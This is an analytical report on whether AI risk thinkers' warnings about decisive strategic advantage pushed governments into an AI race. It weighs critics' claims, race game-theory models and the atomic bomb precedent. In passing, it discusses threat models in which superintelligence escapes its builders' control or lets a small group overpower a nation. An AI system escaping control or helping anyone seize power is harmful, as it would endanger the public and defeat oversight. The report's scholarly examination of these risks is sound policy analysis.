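# Did warnings about decisive AI advantage push governments into a race?

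## The charge against AI risk thinkers and how to test it

For more than two decades, a loose movement of researchers, writers and donors has warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its members most fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Many of them came from two overlapping communities, the rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. They disagree about a great deal, including China, so "AI risk thinkers" is a less misleading name than one that implies a unified group. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than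 people in nearly every domain.

Since 2023, critics have accused AI risk thinkers of helping to start an international race to build the technology they fear. The critics say these thinkers told governments that the first country to build superintelligence would gain overwhelming power, and governments concluded that they had better be first. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an article on the AI Now Institute's website, says the spectre of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations". Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes a related complaint about industry, that the people who warn of extinction are among its biggest champions.

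Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the firm Bismarck Analysis, wrote the fullest version of the charge. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay for the magazine *Palladium*, he argued that the movement had already brought on what it feared once, by inspiring the leading AI companies, and was about to do so again. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and helped found OpenAI months later. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, and gave the movement's ideas about aligning AI with human values as their reason. Landau-Taylor wrote that people in the movement were now lobbying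 legislators. If they persuaded Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he argued, it would "drive research and development for military purposes", as it had with every powerful new technology for a hundred years, rather than regulate AI to a halt.

Landau-Taylor supports his claim about companies by naming donors, founders and dates. His claim about governments was a prediction, made in January 2025, and he supports it only with an analogy and a generalisation about a century of American policy, for which he gives no cases. In 2013 he had asked two rationalist leaders whether raising awareness of AI might speed up the research they opposed. Both knew this "arms race" argument and agreed that it was plausible. Looking back, he says its only flaw was that it was "too grandiose". He had imagined safety researchers sprinting towards AGI because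 of foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, but the acceleration he documents was competition for profit between American companies, not a race between states.

Landau-Taylor is not a complete outsider either. A commenter on the copy of his essay posted to the forum LessWrong pointed out that he had long been involved in the wider rationalist community. People well inside the movement had a similar thought before him. In November 2024, after a US congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Ben West, a former moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote there that he used to think it "a bit silly and self important" to avoid discussing AI's power for fear of setting off an arms race, since defence leaders were obviously not listening to "some random internet charity nerds". "Well, they are and they are," he now wrote. His example was "Situational Awareness",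 a widely read essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had also worked at effective altruist organisations.

The first reply, which a mirror of West's thread attributes to the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, was much harsher. Kulveit thought it plausible that this one act was "so negative that aggregate impact of EA is negative". Another user asked how "we" could have done something so terrible, and a third asked who "we" was supposed to be, given that Aschenbrenner no longer seemed to call himself an effective altruist. David Mathers then asked how anyone knew that Aschenbrenner, or anybody else, had influenced the commission, which should have been the first question. He had searched its report for Aschenbrenner's name and not found it, though he acknowledged that this did not prove much. The thread is good evidence that some commenters felt remorse,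 but it contains very little evidence that Aschenbrenner or anyone else influenced the commission.

### The terms of the charge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in 2014 for a lead in power so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could produce one. In its account, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead grows faster than rivals can close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons, perhaps cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces or defences that stop its missiles, until it can disarm every opponent with little harm to itself. Race framing, a looser idea, means describing AI as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one of them must win. A person can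 do that without holding any view about superintelligence.

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who gave it a stricter meaning than it has in everyday use. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described it as a prophecy that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a solvent bank that collapses in 1932 because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. In another example, close to the subject of this report, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted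 event never happens, as anyone who warns of a catastrophe hopes.

Merton's definition limits the charge to claims that were false when first made and came true because people believed them. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no forecast can alter. The claim that the first builder of superintelligence will dominate is more like the comet, because its truth depends on what the technology can do, and belief in it can at most bring the test forward. The claim that China is racing is more like the bank, because Beijing might start to race on hearing that Washington thinks China is already racing. But it is less clear than with the bank that this claim was false when people first made it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) noted that China had by then announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. Leadership in AI is not the same aim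 as superintelligence, but the announcement is some evidence of a race. If Beijing was already racing, the warning was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, even if later events look like one.

Securitisation, a term from the study of international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. If the audience is not persuaded, the speaker has only tried to securitise the issue. Scholars and essayists who apply the idea to AI disagree about who the speaker is, and AI risk thinkers are one of at least three candidates. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described race talk as a self-fulfilling prophecy some months before Landau-Taylor's essay, also in *Palladium*. She blamed AI companies and their investors, who in her view wanted government support and light regulation. *Analysing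 the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and pointed to state actors and policy pundits, who see AI's military uses as key to national security.

### Four messages that critics run together

Much of the dispute comes from treating four claims as one: that AI will be very powerful, that the first to build it will dominate, that China is racing, and that America must win. None of these claims implies the next. For example, a person may think AI will be immensely powerful but that nobody, including whoever builds it first, will be able to control it.

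The critics are right that practically all AI risk thinkers said AI will be very powerful. Their whole concern depends on that premise.

The evidence on dominance is mixed. Amadori and colleagues, who include the head of the campaign group ControlAI, sorted experts' public statements into "doctrines". The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first builder gains a decisive advantage. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept much the same forecast of AI's speed and power, but expect the builder to lose control of the machine, so that nobody wins. (A third, the "replacement doctrine", predicts automation without either upheaval.) The dominance and extinction doctrines differ on one assumption, that the operators can keep superintelligence under control. Most AI risk thinkers reject or strongly doubt this assumption, and some have argued from there directly against racing. Grace (2026), in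 *AI as a Trojan horse race*, denies that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish country. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* uses Bostrom's own term to argue against a national project to win such an advantage. But Amadori and colleagues say that many experts hedge between doctrines, and among those they quote for the dominance view is Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and is clearly an AI risk thinker. Someone who accepted the forecast of AI's power but ignored the warning about losing control would also have a good argument for hurrying.

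People outside the AI risk movement argued most loudly that China is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that claim, and the demand that America win, to technology executives and investors such as Alexandr Wang and Marc Andreessen. Its account does not come from a neutral party, because Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who had warned against race rhetoric in 2018, was involved in the research behind it. Some AI risk thinkers tried to calm fears of China. A forum user called Dicentra recalled, in West's thread, that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank with effective altruist funding, had done early research to show that Chinese AI was less advanced than officials believed. Others added to those fears. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many in the movement read, explained why the movement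 did not try to slow the companies through regulation: "The biggest problem is China." A commenter in the thread thought an ordinary policy adviser could read that post and reach the same conclusion as the congressional commission. Another, Michael Dickens, took the same passage to mean that a deal with China would be easier than making AI safe, which is a reason not to race.

The claim that "America must win" divides AI risk thinkers most sharply. Landau-Taylor reports that some of them favour strong export controls to keep the West ahead, while others want a treaty and conciliation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had heard that much of the effective altruist policy world in Washington was "quite hawkish" and that key leaders broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He called this rumour and put its likelihood at about 50 per cent. The evidence is firmer for Dario Amodei, whom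 Amadori and colleagues quote as saying that democracies' AI companies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Amodei is both an AI risk thinker and the head of an AI company, Anthropic, which Landau-Taylor treats as a product of the AI risk movement and Werner counts among the labs. Much of the disagreement over blame depends on whether his views are attributed to the movement or to the labs.

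By 2026 the combination was common well beyond the movement. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that "slow down" and "beat China" call for opposite policies, and that many of the big players want to believe both.

### Five links between a warning and a race

For the charge to hold in a particular case, five things must all be true:

1. AI risk thinkers sent the message.
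2. Officials received it.
3. The officials believed it.
4. It changed a decision that they would otherwise have made differently.
5. A rival government responded.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If a reader gives each of the five links an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier links are true, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The links must also concern the same message, so proof that someone warned of extinction does not help show that officials heard a promise of dominance.

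Publications, testimony and letters can settle whether AI risk thinkers sent a message, provided one checks which of the four statements they contain. Showing that governments received it takes evidence such as a meeting, a briefing, a citation or an official who remembers reading it. Dickens looked for such evidence in the congressional commission's list of testimonies and found only one organisation near the movement, CSET, which had given two statements. On a quick skim, neither clearly favoured or opposed an arms race. He also argued that if the commission had adopted the movement's central position, it would have worried far more about AI escaping control, so at most it had listened "selectively". West came to a similar view, proposing that people filter the movement's catchiest ideas "through their preconceived notions". Dickens answered that one ought to be able to anticipate such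 filtering. That is a fair point about blame, but if people did filter the ideas this way, their preconceived notions were also part of the cause.

Showing that officials believed the warnings is harder than showing that they received them, because officials repeat arguments that suit them. Their public statements are weak evidence of belief, so it is better to look at the sacrifices they are willing to make. An official who really expects the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world should accept large sacrifices to get there first, and should be very reluctant to sell a rival the chips it needs.

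Most versions of the charge offer little evidence that the warnings changed a government's decision. Such evidence could be a plan that officials altered after the message reached them, a drafting record, or a participant's account of what the alternative had been. Critics often point instead to similar wording and shared staff. An article in the magazine *Jacobin*, which Habryka copied into West's thread, does this for the American chip controls of October 2022. It lists officials who had worked at CSET or at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and remarks that the text of the rules could have come from a CSET paper. Such facts show that influence was possible, but they fit other explanations just as well. Two groups may use the same phrases because both took them from a third, and a government that already wants to restrict China will hire people who know how to do it. Influence can also run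 from the government to the people it hires. Habryka's best guess was that people took up hawkish views of China after they came to Washington, because any other view put them at a disadvantage there. The decision may also have been coming anyway, since Werner dates the American turn towards trade conflict with China to 2016, well before most officials had heard of AGI.

Landau-Taylor's prediction of a military AI programme could come true without the fifth link, but a race requires a second country to compete. Evidence for this link would be a Chinese decision that came after the American one, that Chinese leaders attributed to it, and that went beyond what they were already doing. Timing alone will mislead. For example, Werner lists a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund of May 2024 among the responses to American export controls, but notes in the same passage that it was the third such round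 of state investment in a decade.

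## How belief in a decisive advantage can create a race, or prevent one

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. Scholars of international relations explain this with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is hard to do with AI, because a data centre that trains a model to find and fix security flaws in a country's own software looks, from outside, much like one that trains a model to break into someone else's.

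Leaders' beliefs about a weapon can matter more than what it can actually do. Karl Mueller makes this point about AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, a state that feared its rival was about to gain that ability might attack first. Another contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI could make such a strike possible. He argues that an attacker could not rehearse it in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys, act at random, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, governments that believe in a decisive advantage may race for one that nobody can gain. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis,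 thinks such a race could end in a stand-off like the nuclear one, with both countries worse off than before.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop AI. It came from Bostrom's institute in Oxford a year before he introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", so at least some AI risk thinkers were worried about races early on.

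In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, skimping on safety affects who wins more than capability does.

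Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of *n* teams shaves a sliver off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by that sliver divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. Against this, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

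*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. If enmity stays at 1 but there are five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Less intuitively, the model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. For the same two teams at an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. At full enmity, the chance is 67% whether teams know only their own capability or each other's as well. For teams that already know their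 own capability, learning their rivals' can make disaster more or less likely.

Sarah Kreps comes close to the opposite conclusion in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage answers in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous because rivals cut corners. The disagreement is partly about which disaster to fear, since Kreps is worried about war through miscalculation, while the only disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is one caused by the AI.

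A stronger belief that the winner takes everything would appear in this model as a rise in *e*. A team that expects the winner to dominate everyone else has reason to see a rival's success as a catastrophe, even if it had nothing against that rival before. It will then accept more risk to avoid losing, even though every team in the model knows the exact odds of disaster. But no team can choose to stay out of the race. Abraham and colleagues similarly criticize the model for leaving out the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest. The model can therefore show how a belief makes a race more dangerous, but not how the belief leads a state to enter one.

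### An invented example with two states

In the following invented example, two states each choose whether to race or show restraint. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Let *d* be the chance, as a state's leaders see it, that being first is decisive. The table shows the payoffs to one of the states.

| | Its rival restrains | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 0 | −100*d* |
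| It races | 20*d* − 8 | −10 |

If only one state races, it may win a prize worth 20 but loses 8 through expense and danger, while its rival risks being dominated, which the rival counts as a loss of 100. If both race, each loses 10.

If the rival restrains itself, racing is better only if 20*d* − 8 is greater than 0, which means *d* must be above 0.4. If the rival races, racing is better if a loss of 10 is smaller than a loss of 100*d*, so *d* need only be above 0.1. A state whose leaders put *d* below 0.1 will therefore restrain itself whatever its rival does. Between 0.1 and 0.4, it will do whatever it expects its rival to do. Above 0.4, it will always race. Two states that both put *d* above 0.4 are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both lose 10 when they could have had 0 by restraining themselves.

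Within the middle range, the more strongly a state believes in a decisive advantage, the less likely its rival has to be to race before the state should race too. At *d* = 0.2, it should race if it sees more than a 29% chance that its rival will. At *d* = 0.3, a 9% chance is enough. The two states may hold different beliefs. If one government becomes convinced that *d* is 0.5, it will race, and a rival that puts *d* at 0.3 will follow, although it would have been content with mutual restraint. A rival that puts *d* at 0.05 will not follow, so the first government will speed up alone and there will be no race.

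Now suppose both states also come to believe that racing is four times as dangerous, because nobody may be able to control the result. The 8 becomes 32 and the 10 becomes 40. Racing alone now yields 20*d* − 32, which is a loss even if being first is certain to be decisive. Joining a rival's race is worthwhile only when *d* is above 0.4. Restraint is therefore best up to *d* = 0.4, and above that the better choice depends on what each state expects the other to do. At *d* = 0.5, a state should now race only if it thinks its rival is more than about 69% likely to race, whereas with the original dangers it would have raced regardless.

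An official who has heard only that superintelligence would be decisive can therefore reach a different decision from one who has also heard that it might be uncontrollable. In this example, the AI risk thinkers' full warning could prevent a race, while the claim about decisive advantage alone would start one. However, the full warning only works if both governments hear it. At *d* = 0.5, a careful state that is sure its rival will race loses 40 if it races too but expects to lose 50 if it holds back, so it does better to race.

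There is a little evidence that people reason in this way. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This is a correlation among participants in an exercise, and those who were already hawkish may have been readier to believe in the advantage. Still, it suggests that believing in the advantage and favouring an aggressive response go together outside a payoff table.

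### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing also give reasons not to race. Advocates of a national project to build superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are reasonably rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman derived three dangers from these assumptions.

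One danger is war. If superintelligence would cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents, China and Russia have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman considered three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to hurry. It might keep the project secret, but the electricity, buildings and supplies involved would make that very hard. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal the research and have more reason to attack if they cannot. Later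 writers turned the threat of sabotage into a proposal for deterrence.

Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that it is more likely if the advantage is decisive. When AI improves gradually, rivals have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap, which also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. A system that could overwhelm every other army would also threaten its builder if it escaped control.

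The last danger is to the winner's own political system. The company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controlled superintelligence could overpower the rest of the United States as well as China, so a race meant to protect democracy might end it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if racing is this dangerous, states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back unless it expects the other to race. The two states in the invented example face the same problem in its middle range. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both cooperate, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to the state it leaves behind. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it is more than 89% sure that its rival is racing. They infer that an agreement could work even if inspectors were far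 from certain to catch cheating.

Their figures are only meant to show an ordering, but this inference also depends on how large they are. If the state left behind gets −100 instead of 0, which seems closer to what complete domination by a rival would mean, it should race once it sees more than about a 7% chance that its rival is racing. Belief in a decisive advantage makes a shared race look worse, as Katzke and Futerman say, but it also makes misplaced trust more dangerous. So inspection might have to be very good after all.

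Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and they think inspectors could tell it apart from ordinary civilian AI. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread the training across many sites or use much less computing power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on arms control Katzke and Futerman draw on, are more pessimistic about AI as a whole. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, so their case depends on superintelligence being an exception.

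A more serious weakness is that the argument may not persuade the governments that most need persuading. In an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves, Washington is 90% confident of controlling superintelligence, and believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington holds back. Washington regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control of the superintelligence. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so Washington builds. (If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would leave only a 2% chance that anyone does, but a government that cares only about national survival will not choose on that basis.) The choice to build would be even easier for a government that was more confident in its engineers, or more convinced that China would go ahead regardless. Such a government may not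 worry about the third danger either, if its decision-makers expect to be the ones in control.

Katzke and Futerman can answer that China would be running the same risks, so it would also prefer mutual restraint. That is a good reply to a government that has never considered whether China might hold back, but not to one that has looked at the evidence and decided it won't. The reply also depends on Chinese leaders being as worried about losing control as Katzke and Futerman think they should be. The logic of the game doesn't guarantee that they are, so evidence is needed to establish what China actually believed and did.

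Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) face a similar difficulty in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. To account for dangers such as nuclear instability and misuse of a perfectly obedient AGI, they then reduce the payoff for a shared race from 2 to 1. But racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. To break the dilemma, the dangers would also have to reduce the payoff for racing alone, as they do in the invented example when the 8 becomes 32.

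Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore question how much a country would gain by winning the race. A country whose AI was at "level 30" might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one that was only slightly behind, and a rival could close much of the gap by stealing the leader's models. They also reject the idea that a state must take its rival's decision as given. If one country races, the other becomes more likely to, so a country that races because it expects its rival to do so helps bring that about. They allow that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, though they are unsure even about that. The objection seems sound if the rival's choice is already fixed, and a state has good reason to find out whether it is before acting.

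### When the prisoner's dilemma applies

The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues gives a formula for telling the two kinds of game apart. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

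A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the harm from the danger is *c*. If the gain is greater than the harm, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and will both accelerate. If the harm is greater, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable but so is mutual acceleration. For example, if being first is worth 100 more than being second and *x* is 0.2, the expected gain from accelerating is 30. Leaders would have to put the harm from the danger above 30 before an agreement to go slowly could hold.

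In this model, no country will hold back while its rival accelerates, however great the danger. Both countries already bear *c* once one of them accelerates, and it doesn't increase when the second joins in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since two countries racing may well be more dangerous than one. In the invented example, racing in response to a rival has a downside of its own, so a state with a low enough *d* stays out.

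The report also includes a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from their AI, which may favour either pace. The sooner they expect AGI, the less these returns matter and the more their choice depends on weighing the first-mover advantage against the risk of catastrophe. A warning that AGI is close therefore gives leaders more reason to hurry if they think the advantage outweighs the risk, and more reason to cooperate if they think the opposite.

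The model assumes that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, which is its main limitation for assessing the charge against AI risk thinkers. According to the charge, one government adopted a belief and another responded to its behaviour, and the model cannot represent that sequence. It also does not show which game the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured *A*, *B* or *c*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, added the option of sabotage and found that the two countries would settle into sabotaging each other, though mounting existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

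### Fulfilling a prophecy or merely being right

In the invented example, a forecast that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling only in the middle range of *d*, where each state does what it expects the other to do. Below that range, a false alarm does no harm, because the state that hears it will restrain itself anyway. Above it, the forecast is correct, but the states would have raced without it. Believing that being first is decisive doesn't make it true, but the claim can raise *d*. That can move a state into the middle range, where a false alarm can start a race, or above it, where the state will race without one.

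In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) distinguishes a self-fulfilling prophecy from a correct forecast by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief did. An insolvent bank will fail even if its depositors trust it, but a sound bank that fails only because they panic would have survived if they had trusted it. For AI, the test is whether China would have raced if Washington had believed that China was not racing and had acted on that belief.

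Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may be meaningless to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. Biggs requires only that the crowd would have gone home quietly if the police had shown restraint. This makes the charge easier to test, because a critic no longer has to prove that China had no intention of racing when Americans first said it did, only that Chinese intentions were undecided enough for American behaviour to settle them.

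The belief must also drive the behaviour. Merton's main example was racial discrimination. White Americans thought black Americans were less intelligent, denied them a proper education and then cited the results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have given black Americans a proper education. Likewise, officials who already wanted to hold China back might have used warnings about superintelligence to justify policies they would have pursued anyway.

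Finally, Biggs calls something a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of those involved misunderstand what is happening and take the result of their own actions as proof that they were right. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so it is a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. By this standard, two governments that each knew the other was racing only in response would not be in a self-fulfilling prophecy either. They would need a way to check on each other, whereas governments that had mistaken the cause might change course if somebody explained it to them. Merton was less hopeful about explanation. He thought people had to abandon the original assumption to break the circle, but that false ideas rarely vanish "when confronted with the truth".

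A government that fears domination might act on a doubtful belief of this kind for the same reason that a depositor acts on a rumour about a bank. Biggs points out that the depositor loses little by withdrawing his money from a sound bank, but may lose everything by leaving it in a bad one. Waiting for better evidence adds to the risk. Biggs adds that some people gain by spreading a false belief, such as politicians who provoke a foreign country and then tell their voters that it attacked without cause.

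Even so, such prophecies seem to be less common than the idea's popularity suggests. Merton's bank run had a real counterpart in the Chicago panic of 1932, but Biggs cites research that found the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived. More generally, he finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Teachers' expectations do affect pupils' results, but usually modestly, and most of those expectations are accurate to begin with. A race that follows a warning is therefore poor evidence that the warning caused it.

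## The precedent of the physicists and the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of scientists telling governments that a weapon nobody had yet built could be decisive. Critics of AI risk thinkers cite it because physicists who feared a German bomb helped create an American one, while supporters of a national AGI project cite it because the American project worked.

### What the physicists told governments

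In the summer of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard and two other Hungarian refugees persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein and Szilard (1939) told him that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain to work, and that very powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Their only evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

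Einstein and Szilard asked Roosevelt for much less than a Manhattan Project. They wanted him to choose someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, look for uranium ore and raise money for university laboratories, partly from private donors. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless lists their letter as a call for a Manhattan Project. The letter launched the project only in a loose sense, although the US National Archives' page on the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* repeats the common view that it did. Roosevelt received the letter in October 1939, after war had begun in Europe, and did not approve a serious atomic programme for another two years.

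By then the British were pressing him to act, largely because of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had written. They estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They called the weapon "practically irresistible", but thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians.

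Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that Germany was building a bomb. They thought it conceivable, since all the theory had been published, but also quite possible that no German had yet seen how to do it. They suggested ways of finding out, such as tracking German uranium purchases and the movements of the chemist most likely to run the separation plant, but they wanted production to start at once, without waiting for the results. They argued that no shelter would protect against such a bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb was to threaten to use one in return, and that it would be too late to start building one once Germany was known to have the weapon. In the invented example with two states, this corresponds to a very high *d*, at which a state races whatever it expects its rival to do.

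They also saw the danger that critics now describe about AI. They wrote that even a rumour connecting uranium separation with a bomb might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines", so they asked for strict secrecy.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds the two physicists' analysis fundamentally sound but their figure for the critical mass far too low. The error made the bomb look easier to build than it was, which can only have strengthened the case for urgency. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and was likely to bring "decisive results in the war". Roosevelt approved the American programme that October. According to Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, every history of the period acknowledges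 the memorandum's part in setting up the committee and the British and American projects.

The evidence therefore clearly shows that the physicists told officials about a decisive weapon, and that officials believed them and acted on it. It is less certain what governments would have done otherwise. Belfield thinks the United States would not have made such an effort unless scientists had pressed for it and volunteered. In its peak year the project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been harder to justify in peacetime. He thinks the scientists may have brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, though that estimate is a guess. The physics was public and several countries had people who could follow it, so somebody else might well have written a similar memorandum if Frisch and Peierls had not.

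### A race against nobody

Germany considered a crash programme to build a bomb but, by Belfield's account, decided against it in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were scarce. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project, supposedly in a race with Germany, achieved its first chain reaction that December, six months after the German decision.

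The discovery that there was no German bomb project made little difference. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard about it from a British colleague in the autumn of 1944 and resigned. He was the only scientist to do so, and he kept his reasons secret under threat of deportation. Pablo, a commenter on Belfield's essay, pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos could have known what Rotblat knew. Many who had joined because of the German threat stayed after it had gone.

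Another commenter accused Belfield of hindsight bias. In 1940 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to support a project meant to deter Hitler. This seems correct, and it makes the decision to continue the project after 1944 much harder to defend than the original warning.

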